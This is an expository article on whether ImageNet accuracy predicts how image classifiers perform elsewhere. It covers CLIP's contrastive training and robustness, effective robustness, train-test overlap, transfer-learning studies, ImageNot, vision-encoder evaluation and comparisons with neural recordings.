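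CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones, and other kinds of model showed similar drops. The factors most strongly associated with the extra errors were texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting. The link with texture suggests that the objects themselves were unfamiliar, while the other two factors concern how the objects were photographed. Accuracy also fell about three times as much in the classes that differ most between rich and poor homes, such as roofs and floors, as in those that differ least, such as pens. Image resolution and the number of training images per class explained very little of the drop.

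These are correlations, and the "typical" pictures were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so a picture's difference from them partly reflects how hard it is for networks to classify. Changing how a model uses texture is a better test of the texture explanation. A model trained to rely less on texture gained 4.1% in accuracy on the low-income pictures marked for texture, compared with 0.8% over all pictures. Unfamiliar surfaces therefore seem to cause some of the errors, though the improvement closes only a small part of the gap.

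Labels are a more serious concern in Dollar Street than in ObjectNet. The annotators disagreed with the labels of 2,476 photographs (18.1%). Gustafson and colleagues showed these photographs to 79 people from six countries, who rejected the label about half the time. People from the region where the photograph was taken rejected it slightly more often than outsiders did (49.1% against 46.8%), so outsiders' ignorance of local objects does not explain the disputes. The comparison does not show whether disputed labels are more common in photographs from poor homes, as they would have to be to contribute to the income gap.

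Some apparent classifier errors on Dollar Street may come from its labels, which sometimes name an object by its use. DeVries and colleagues found that "refrigerator" could refer to pots and pans in which a poor household keeps things cool. For a straw mat labelled "bed", *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) separately adds a description of the function, "object used for sleeping", and the object's ordinary name, "straw mat". Under the original label, a classifier that outputs "mat" gets no credit even though it has recognised the object.

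## CLIP: a model not trained on ImageNet's labels

The six networks that did badly on ObjectNet in 2019 had all been trained on ImageNet's photographs, so their failures could have come from deep learning in general or from training on ImageNet in particular. In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that can sort pictures into ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP matched the accuracy of an older network trained on ImageNet and kept much more of that accuracy on pictures unlike ImageNet's.

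### Learning from captions

Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures from the web, paired with their accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for 500,000 words and phrases and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. Most of the search terms came from Wikipedia, and they added any missing WordNet entries. The search terms therefore included the names of ImageNet's classes, though nobody checked that the pictures matched those names.

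CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum, which lies between −1 and 1, is the similarity s of the picture and the caption.

During training, CLIP receives a batch of N pairs and has to work out which caption belongs to which picture. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

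loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(τsᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(τsᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼᵢ) ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of picture i and caption j, and τ is a scale factor that training adjusts along with the weights. The first fraction is the probability CLIP gives to the true caption of picture i among all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the true picture for caption i.

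The table shows a made-up batch of three pairs, with τ = 10. The true pairs are on the diagonal.

| | "our new desk" | "Rex at the beach" | "sailing at dawn" | Probability of the true caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a desk | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 84% |
| Photo of a dog by the sea | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 71% |
| Photo of a boat | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 94% |
| Probability of the true picture | 91% | 79% | 87% | |

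For the dog, the scaled similarities are 0, 3 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 20.1 and 7.4, which sum to 28.5, so the true caption gets 20.1/28.5 = 71%. The negative logarithm of 0.71 is 0.35. Averaging the six such values in the table gives a loss of 0.18, whereas a model that guessed blindly would have a loss of 1.10. Training gradually lowers the loss by making true pairs more similar and other pairs less similar. For example, the sea in the dog photo makes the photo a little too similar to the sailing caption, and lowering that similarity from 0.2 to 0 would reduce the loss to 0.12.

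CLIP was trained in batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Several captions in a batch that large will usually mention a dog, so CLIP has to use details such as the breed or the setting to match an image of a dog to its caption.

### From phrases to classes

To classify ImageNet pictures, researchers give CLIP's text encoder one phrase for each of the 1,000 classes, such as "a photo of a desk". CLIP compares each picture with every phrase and assigns it the class whose phrase is most similar. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the task. This comparison works like the last layer of an ordinary classifier, except that the weights for each class come from the text encoder.

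CLIP's accuracy depends on how the class names are worded. Captions are seldom a single word, and a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, uses "crane" for both a bird and a machine. Putting "a photo of a" before each class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging over 80 phrasings, including "a photo of a big" and "a photo of a small", added another 3.5 points. The best CLIP model reached a top-1 accuracy of 76.2%.

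The task was not entirely new to CLIP, although its results are called "zero-shot". Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP on full validation sets while developing it. Its training data probably also included images of most of the classes, captioned with the class names. In another test, five people identified 37 breeds of cat and dog given only the breed names, and averaged 54%. One example photograph per breed raised this to 76%. Zero-shot CLIP scored 93.5%, presumably because many of its training captions named the breed.

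### Equal on ImageNet, unequal elsewhere

A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet also scores 76.2%, so Radford and colleagues compared the two models on other test sets that use ImageNet's classes. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | What it contains | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the ordinary validation photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs collected by the old procedure | 64.3 | 70.1 |
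| ImageNet-R | paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 classes | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches of the classes | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ObjectNet | household objects in random poses and rooms | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, from 200 classes | 2.7 | 77.1 |

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable, because some of the sets have fewer classes. That is probably why CLIP scores higher on renditions than on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

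The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative. The set contains only photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design, so it was bound to do badly. Among ImageNet-trained networks slightly more accurate than a ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet also comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. CLIP's high score mainly shows that it makes different mistakes from a ResNet.

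Nobody filtered the other sets against a particular network, and CLIP is ahead of the ResNet-101 on all of them. Its lead is smallest on ImageNetV2, where it scored 6.1 points lower than on ImageNet, about half the ResNet-101's drop of 11.9. The five trained people in the 2020 comparison lost only about half a point, though under a different scoring rule.

### Effective robustness

Two models with the same ImageNet score are easy to compare. When the scores differ, the more accurate model will usually also do better on shifted images, and this can be mistaken for robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that corrects for this. They call it effective robustness:

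ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test images, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted ones. The function β gives the accuracy on the shifted images expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same acc₁. A model that only matches this expected accuracy has an effective robustness of zero.

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 can serve as β. For a model at 76.2% on the old images, it predicts

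1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4%

The ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, almost exactly as predicted. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness is about 5.7 points.

Taori and colleagues fitted their line after replacing each accuracy p with its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. A straight line on ordinary axes gives impossible values for weak models. For example, the formula above predicts −9.1% accuracy on the new images for a model that scores 10% on the old ones. Around 76%, the simpler line is good enough, as the ResNet-101 result shows.

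The group tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Ordinary ImageNet networks lay very close to the line for ImageNetV2, whatever their architecture. Most methods designed to make networks robust did not raise them above that line. Adversarial training, for instance, protects against tiny deliberate changes to an image, but a model's robustness to such attacks had practically no correlation with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05).

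Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes from the full ImageNet database was 2.1 points above the line, and networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs were 1.5 points above it. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million photographs from Google was 0.2 points below. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to real changes in data would probably require new algorithms, so CLIP's 5.7 points a few months later were a surprise.

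### What tuning on ImageNet does

OpenAI's announcement of CLIP offered an explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and performance elsewhere. It suggested that models trained on a benchmark "cheat", like a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past questions. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, so its ImageNet score should better predict its performance on other pictures.

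Radford and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on the vectors from CLIP's image encoder, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. They left the encoder itself unchanged. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they compare to about three years of progress by the best models. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 but fell on the other four sets, most on ImageNet-R (by 4.7 points) and least on ImageNet-A (by 1.9).

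Even on ImageNetV2, most of the effective robustness disappeared. The tuned model scored 85.4% on ImageNet, for which the line predicts 74.6% on ImageNetV2. It scored 75.9%, so its advantage shrank from 5.7 points to 1.3. Less tuning had a smaller effect. With 16 labelled pictures per class, the classifier was about as accurate on ImageNet as zero-shot CLIP but less robust.

Retraining the whole network can have a similar effect. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), tuning raised the ImageNet accuracy of a model trained on two billion captioned pictures from 66% to 76%, but lowered its average over the five shifted sets from 54% to 48%. For a larger model trained on a different collection, the average fell from 76% to 71%. A third model's average stayed at 64%, so tuning does not always lower it.

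These experiments are some of the best evidence that a higher ImageNet score can reflect familiarity with ImageNet. The encoder in OpenAI's test did not change. The new classifier only learned to predict ImageNet's labels from the encoder's vectors, which raised the ImageNet score by 9 points but did not improve accuracy on sketches or on objects in unusual positions.

Some of the gain may come from learned labelling habits, such as which object gets the label when a photograph shows several. These habits would help on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, where the photographs and labels come from similar procedures, but would help little with a sketch of a single object. This explanation would also fit the 2026 relabelling, where image-and-text models gained more from the new labels than supervised models did. Radford and colleagues wrote that they could not say with confidence where the gain came from.

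### Variety or language

The exam analogy doesn't explain why CLIP does well on sketches. CLIP differed from ordinary ImageNet networks in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from language, the use of phrases at test time, and the loss function.

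To isolate the effect of language, the researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags. A picture labelled "payphone", for example, had the title "A Phone Call at Night". The text contained the class name in 94% of cases. The researchers then trained networks on the captions, as CLIP does, and the same kind of networks on the labels of the same pictures. The caption-trained networks fell roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from language had not made them more robust.

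They also did the reverse with 15 million Flickr pictures from outside ImageNet. They searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, used the matches as labels and discarded the text. A network that learned first from the pictures alone and then from these labels was about as accurate as a CLIP model trained on the full captions, even though it used no language model.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing. The number of images alone could not be the cause, because earlier experiments had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. On this account, language helps indirectly, because using captions means researchers don't have to sort 400 million pictures into classes and can therefore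 train on a much wider range of pictures.

The main weakness of the first experiment is that the best caption-trained network reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, and language might do more for stronger models. The experiments also show that the choice of images matters, but not why. Varied web images could help simply because they include pictures much like the ones in the tests.

### Near-copies of the test pictures

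ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are difficult for networks trained on ImageNet because ImageNet contains few sketches and paintings. The web has many, and CLIP's training data may have included some of the test images. Radford and colleagues checked 35 test datasets for images that also appeared in the training data. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a model's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. However, *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders cannot repeat this check because OpenAI has not released the training data.

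In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures on which other researchers had trained their own versions of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of only 0.04%. But ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 2.67% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with only 0.14% for LAION-400M. This overlap gives supervised models an advantage on the original benchmark.

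CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled images in LAION. It classified 35% of the sketches correctly when LAION had nothing much like them, and up to 69% when LAION had a copy. This does not prove that the copies helped, since the web has more pictures of common objects, which may be easier to recognise.

The group therefore removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again. For each test picture, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that photograph was. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a cat had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION picture with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. Afterwards, the test pictures were no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's.

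If near-copies were the main reason for CLIP's success, the retrained model should have done about as badly as an ImageNet network. Its accuracy fell on some of the test sets but stayed high overall. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that very similar pictures cannot explain CLIP's performance and that other properties of the training data must matter.

This agrees with the finding of Fang and colleagues that the training data are decisive, and rules out the explanation that the data simply contained close matches to the test images. The deletion removed the pictures closest to each test sketch, but LAION probably still had many other sketches, which could teach CLIP what drawn objects look like. Recognising a new sketch after seeing many others is a useful ability, but the result does not show that CLIP can recognise objects in a style it has never encountered.

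CLIP's results on handwritten digits suggest that it generalises poorly to images unlike those it was trained on. Zero-shot CLIP got 88% right on a standard set of digits, where people get 99.75%, and even a very simple classifier using raw pixels did better. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no pictures like these. Web pictures are so varied that test sets rarely contain anything unlike them, which makes CLIP more useful than a network trained on ImageNet but also makes its ability to generalise harder to measure.

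### CLIP's own shortcuts

A model that has not trained on ImageNet cannot learn cues that predict labels only in ImageNet. It can still learn shortcuts from web data, which will raise its score on any test set that contains them. Radford and colleagues noted this risk in 2021.

The test sets compared above are poorly suited to finding such shortcuts, because their creators had the weaknesses of ImageNet networks in mind. CounterAnimal, which Volkov and colleagues also list as derived from ImageNet, was designed to test CLIP instead. Its creators sorted photographs of each animal by background and looked for pairs of backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed greatly, such as snow and grass for polar bears. Other CLIP models, with different architectures and training data, also did worse on the unusual backgrounds, but ImageNet networks were much less affected.

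The CounterAnimal result partly reverses the earlier one, but the test images were selected in a way that disadvantages CLIP, just as ImageNet-A's were for the ResNet. The dataset includes these backgrounds because a CLIP model performed poorly on them, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate how often CLIP fails on animal photographs in general. CounterAnimal does show that CLIP uses backgrounds as shortcuts, and that a model can have high effective robustness on five test sets but not on a sixth. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

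### Successors up to 2026

Google's SigLIP models replace CLIP's multiple-choice task with yes-or-no questions. In the batch of three above, the model would judge separately whether each of the nine combinations of picture and caption is a true pair, without comparing it with the rest of the batch. SigLIP 2, released in February 2025, combines this task with other training tasks, such as writing captions.

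In the 2026 tests by Volkov and colleagues, the largest SigLIP 2 model scored about ten points higher on ImageNet's official labels than CLIP had in 2021, partly because the tests left out images that show none of the 1,000 classes. The supervised EfficientNetV2 was about as accurate as SigLIP 2, so the two can be compared in the same way as CLIP and the ResNet-101. SigLIP 2 scored almost 8 points higher than EfficientNetV2 on objects cut tightly out of their photographs, and about 2 points higher on the wider crops.

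The model trained on captions again keeps more of its accuracy when the pictures change, but its lead is far smaller than CLIP's lead of 35 to 51 points over the ResNet-101 on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet. The tests are too different to show whether supervised models have caught up, because cropping a photograph changes it less than replacing it with a sketch.

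## Whether better ImageNet scores carried over to other data and tasks

ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the sketches all test whether a network can name ImageNet's own classes in other pictures. Many engineers adapted networks trained on ImageNet to other tasks, such as telling car models apart or finding every pedestrian in a street scene. Researchers call this transfer. If the networks with the best ImageNet scores also did best on these tasks, that would be strong evidence that the benchmark measured something general.

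### Reusing a trained network

The last layer of an ImageNet network turns a vector into 1,000 class scores, so it is no use for a different list of classes. The earlier layers, which compute the vector, may still be useful. There are two common ways to reuse them:

- With frozen features, the engineer replaces the last layer with a new linear classifier and trains only that, leaving all the other layers unchanged. ResNet-50 computes 2,048 numbers per picture, so a classifier for 196 car models has about 196 × 2,048 ≈ 401,000 weights to learn, compared with about 25 million in the whole network.
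- With fine-tuning, the engineer also replaces the last layer but then trains every layer on the new pictures. ImageNet training supplies only the starting weights.

The engineer can also train the same architecture from random weights, using only the new pictures. ImageNet then influences only the choice of architecture, which researchers adopted because it scored well on ImageNet.

Transfer from ImageNet changed object detection in 2014. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) described a system called R-CNN. A separate program first proposes about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object. R-CNN resizes each region to a fixed-size square, runs it through AlexNet and scores the resulting vector with a linear classifier for each class. PASCAL VOC had too few pictures to train a network of AlexNet's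 size, so the team trained it on ImageNet first and then fine-tuned it on PASCAL. R-CNN was far more accurate than earlier detectors, which relied on hand-designed features, and starting from ImageNet weights soon became standard.

This shows that ImageNet training was useful for detection, but not that a higher ImageNet score makes a better detector. Later comparisons found that it usually does, although other choices in the detector's design mattered more, according to Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*

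### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

Kornblith and colleagues systematically tested the link between ImageNet accuracy and transfer. They adapted 16 convolutional networks, with top-1 ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, to each of 12 other datasets, which had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. The datasets covered subjects such as food, birds, flowers, pets, textures, and indoor and outdoor scenes, and included Caltech 101, the old benchmark on which a bank of edge filters had done well.

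The table shows how closely a network's average accuracy on these datasets followed its ImageNet accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The researchers used logits, as Taori's group later did.

| How the network learned the new task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen ImageNet features | 0.99 |
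| Fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| From scratch, all 12 datasets | 0.55 |
| From scratch, the 5 larger datasets | 0.86 |
| From scratch, the 7 datasets with under 10,000 pictures | 0.29 |

Networks that were better at naming ImageNet's classes were also better at telling apart flowers, textures and dishes of food. Fine-tuning a good ImageNet network matched or beat the best published results on half of the datasets. It also outperformed several methods designed specifically for transfer. These results are the strongest evidence for ImageNet as a general benchmark, because the networks' designers had mostly been trying to raise their ImageNet scores.

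The correlation of 0.99 held only when all the networks were trained the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used the frozen features of publicly available networks, the correlation was low and could have been due to chance. They traced the problem to four training choices, including dropout and label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the right class. Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they worsened transfer by about as much as switching from the best network to the worst. A network could therefore gain a little on ImageNet from a change that made its features much less useful for other tasks. Fine-tuning largely removed this problem because it lets the features change.

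### When ImageNet training added little

Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but the gain was very small for cars and aircraft. The best network classified 93.3% of cars correctly after fine-tuning and 92.7% when trained from scratch. For aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has more pictures of cars than the car dataset does (12,455 against 8,144), but it sorts them into only ten classes, such as sports cars. The car dataset has 196 classes, which differ by make, model and year, and a network can classify ImageNet's cars correctly without learning these differences.

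Architectures that did better on ImageNet also classified cars and aircraft more accurately, even when trained from scratch. Starting from features learned on ImageNet hardly improved accuracy on these tasks.

ImageNet training also saved time. Fine-tuned networks got close to their best accuracy after an average of 1,151 training steps, compared with 19,531 for networks trained from scratch. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) found that saving time was also the main benefit in object detection. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, detectors that started from random weights did no worse than those that started from ImageNet weights, provided they trained for longer. This was true even with only 10% of the COCO training data. The paper's best detector, which used only COCO data, scored 50.9 for average precision, a measure of how well it found and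 located objects. That was on par with the top entries in the 2017 COCO contest, which had used ImageNet.

Raghu and colleagues (2019) found a similar limit in *Transfusion*, a study of chest X-rays and retinal photographs. According to the summary in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021), starting from ImageNet weights did not significantly improve performance for any of a range of architectures. The 2021 paper attributes this to the difference between ordinary photographs and medical images. The size of the two medical datasets may be another reason, because Kornblith and colleagues had found that the benefit of ImageNet training often shrinks quickly as the new dataset grows.

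### Pictures taken for a purpose

All 12 datasets in the 2018 study came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google, much like ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt therefore chose six datasets collected for practical work. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each, from AlexNet to designs from 2022, and searched extensively for the best training settings.

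The table covers the networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy. Its last column gives the expected gain on each task for one extra point on ImageNet, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training images | Correlation | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in wildlife-camera pictures | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
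| Labelling proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Classifying land use in satellite pictures | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The wildlife cameras take pictures automatically when something moves, so the animals often appear at difficult angles. Some pictures labeled with an animal don't show it, because every frame in a sequence gets the same label. A network that scores ten points higher on ImageNet would be expected to score only 1.1 points higher on these pictures.

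Scores on a task can stay flat as ImageNet scores rise because the task is too easy. That is true of the satellite pictures, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored at least 98.5%. But grading eye disease still left room for improvement. More varied colours and distortions in the training images raised the score by about 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. With these and other improvements, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890, while the winner of a public contest on the same data had scored 0.936. Better training therefore helped more than choosing a network with a higher ImageNet score.

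The range of networks does not explain why the two studies reached such different conclusions, since the networks in the 2018 study were at least as close together in ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues also found that neither dataset size nor the number of classes explained the difference. When they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, they found a strong correlation, as in 2018.

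Averaging probably explains part of the difference. The 0.96 correlation is for average accuracy over 12 datasets, and averaging removes much of the variation specific to one dataset. The correlations in the table above are for single tasks. But averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 is also a single dataset.

Fang and colleagues suspect that the main reason is where the pictures came from. By a standard measure of how much two image collections differ, the six practical datasets were further from ImageNet than the 12 from the web. But within the six, distance from ImageNet does not predict the results very well. Microscope images had the largest gain per point even though they look nothing like ImageNet, while photographs of leaves, which look more like it, had almost none.

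For four of the six tasks, including the wildlife pictures, a network's average score on the other practical datasets predicted its performance better than its ImageNet score did. The networks therefore seem to differ in some way that affects several practical tasks and that ImageNet accuracy only partly captures.

Early gains on ImageNet seem to have carried over better than later ones. On four of the six tasks, Fang and colleagues found little or no benefit from architectures designed after VGG, Oxford's 2014 network. *DeepGaze IIE* (2021) reports a similar pattern for predicting which parts of a picture people look at. Accuracy rose steeply from AlexNet to ResNet-50, more slowly up to DenseNet-201, and then fell for networks with still higher ImageNet scores.

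### A dataset built to be unlike ImageNet

The architectures might have succeeded because of particular features of ImageNet, such as its many dog breeds or its hand-checked labels. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* by building a dataset of the same size (1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each) but with very different content.

They started with LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.8 billion captioned web pictures, and looked for WordNet nouns in the captions. They removed every noun that belonged to an ImageNet class and those with too few pictures. For each remaining noun, they used the language model RoBERTa to choose the pictures whose captions were closest in meaning to its dictionary definition. Because the comparison used only text, it could not favour pictures that looked like ImageNet's. Finally, they used CLIP to select the 1,000 classes whose names best matched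 their pictures. The classes, such as "cleats" and "batter", are largely unrelated, and nobody checked the labels. A network trained to tell whether a picture came from this dataset or ImageNet was right 97.0% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch on ImageNot, so no network had learned anything from ImageNet. Researchers who expect a particular network to win may tune the others less carefully, so the pair set the same amount of tuning for every network in advance.

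The nine architectures finished in exactly the same order as on ImageNet:

1. EfficientNetV2
2. ConvNeXt
3. Vision Transformer
4. ResNet-152
5. Inception v3
6. DenseNet-161
7. MobileNetV3
8. VGG-19
9. AlexNet

Some of this order was predictable, since AlexNet was likely to come last. But the order also held for networks with very similar ImageNet scores, such as EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt.

Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot than on ImageNet. AlexNet's fell from 57% to about 40%, and EfficientNetV2's fell from 85% to about 60%. But EfficientNetV2, the best network, was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt found that, across all nine networks they compared, relative improvements over AlexNet were nearly the same on the two datasets.

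Wrong labels could produce this pattern. If 30% of ImageNot's test labels had nothing to do with the pictures, every network would lose about 30% of its accuracy, and the ratios between their accuracies would stay the same. That is close to what happened, although noisy training labels and more varied pictures must also have lowered the scores. The results on the two datasets are less alike if we compare errors rather than accuracies. EfficientNetV2 makes about 65% fewer errors than AlexNet on ImageNet, but only about a third fewer on ImageNot.

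ImageNot was less useful than ImageNet as training material. When Salaudeen and Hardt reused frozen features for CIFAR-10, those learned from ImageNet did notably better. Careful labelling may have improved the features that networks learned, even though it wasn't needed to find out which architecture was best.

The choice of architectures may make the result look more general than it is. Salaudeen and Hardt picked influential designs, judging influence partly by whether popular software libraries included them. A design that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to become popular. Tuggener and colleagues (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, avoided this problem by sampling 500 convolutional architectures at random. They trained each from scratch. Architectures with low error on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects, but they tended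 to do worse than the others on a dataset called Powerline.

ImageNot's size probably also helped to preserve the models' ranking. In the 2018 study, ImageNet accuracy predicted the performance of models trained from scratch much better on the larger datasets than on the small ones. Like ImageNet, ImageNot consists of web pictures, so it doesn't test the explanation that Fang and colleagues favour.

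### Rankings and scores

Networks ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, but their scores were different. The scores also changed on the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, while the order hardly did. A network that is right 85% of the time on ImageNet may therefore not be right about 85% of the time on other data, even if it still outperforms the same networks.

Salaudeen and Hardt argue that a good benchmark should mainly provide reliable rankings. This is reasonable for researchers who want to know which of two designs is better, but a clinic deciding whether a program can grade eye photographs without a doctor also needs to know how often the program will be wrong. It can only find out by testing the program on its own kind of photographs. A ranking can also hold overall while some people benefit less than others, as happened with household photographs from Africa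 and Europe.

On the wildlife pictures, even the ranking was unreliable. A correlation r can be converted into the chance that two networks come in the same order on both tests. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, this chance is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For the wildlife pictures, r = 0.17 gives a 55% chance that the network with the higher ImageNet score also does better on the task, hardly better than a coin toss. The correlation of 0.96 for fine-tuning in the 2018 study gives 91%. For skin cancer, r = 0.44 gives 65%, so the ImageNet ranking was of some use in picking the better network, but ten more points on ImageNet would bring only half a point on the task.

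The wildlife correlation comes from at most 18 networks, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.6. With AlexNet and the other weak networks included, the overall trend was clearly upward. The wildlife result therefore does not contradict the general finding that networks with much higher ImageNet scores tend to do better elsewhere, but it suggests that small differences in score between good networks are a poor guide for this kind of picture. Someone who wants to count animals would do better to try several good networks on their own pictures than to pick the one with the highest ImageNet score.

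### Choosing image encoders in 2025 and 2026

Many image networks now serve as image encoders in multimodal models, where they turn each picture into vectors that a language model can process. Testing an encoder properly means building and training a multimodal model around it. This is expensive, so developers often test the encoder alone, for example by measuring its ImageNet accuracy.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how well low-compute tests of vision encoders predict their results in multimodal models. They paired 70 encoders with each of three small language models, trained all 210 combinations and tested them on 11 benchmarks that involve answering questions about pictures and describing them. One of the low-compute tests was linear probing, which trains a linear classifier on an encoder's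 frozen features and is also a common way to measure ImageNet accuracy. Its rank correlation with the multimodal results was between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the language model. With a correlation in that range, linear probing would pick the better of two encoders roughly two times in three.

One reason is that recognising objects is only part of what these models have to do. With one of the language models, the largest DINOv2 encoder scored 87.5 on questions about whether an object was present, and a small MetaCLIP 2 encoder scored 83.3. On questions that required reading text in the picture, DINOv2 scored 10.0 and MetaCLIP 2 scored 23.2. A classification test would not reveal this weakness unless reading helped to identify the classes.

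Yang and colleagues proposed a test that also takes the language model into account. It checks whether pictures that are similar according to the encoder have captions that are similar according to the language model. Its rank correlation with the multimodal results was between 0.82 and 0.90. They compared different settings of the test on the same encoders, so its advantage may be smaller on new ones. They report that testing the encoder alone is still the most common practice.

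In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained encoders of the same design for different lengths of time before connecting them to a language model. Longer training raised ImageNet accuracy but did not improve the average score on 16 benchmarks of questions about pictures. Encoders that started from random weights and learned together with the language model did about as well. Brown and colleagues continued training most of the encoders after connecting them, which may have evened out their earlier differences. Yang and colleagues kept theirs frozen, so an encoder's initial quality probably mattered more in their experiment.

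Most multimodal models still use a separately trained encoder. Kimi K3 is a recent exception. Its developers trained the encoder from scratch together with the language model, so they could not choose a finished encoder based on its ImageNet accuracy.

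## Whether better classifiers see more as people do

Accuracy measures only how many answers are right, so two observers can have the same accuracy and still make mistakes on different pictures or use different cues. Neuroscientists hoped that more accurate networks would also work more like the visual system and so help explain it. Researchers have tested this by comparing networks' internal activity with recordings from monkeys' brains, and by checking whether networks and people get the same pictures wrong.

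### Predicting neurons from a network

In monkeys and people, visual signals pass from area V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), and each area responds to more complex features than the last. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) used recordings from 88 neurons in V4 and 168 in IT, taken from two macaque monkeys as they viewed 2,560 greyscale pictures. Each picture had a computer-drawn object in a random position, pose and size on a natural background. Each appeared for a tenth of a second and was shown about 50 times, because a neuron's response varies from one showing to the next.

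No single unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron. The researchers therefore predicted each neuron's responses from a weighted sum of many units' activity:

y = Xw + ε

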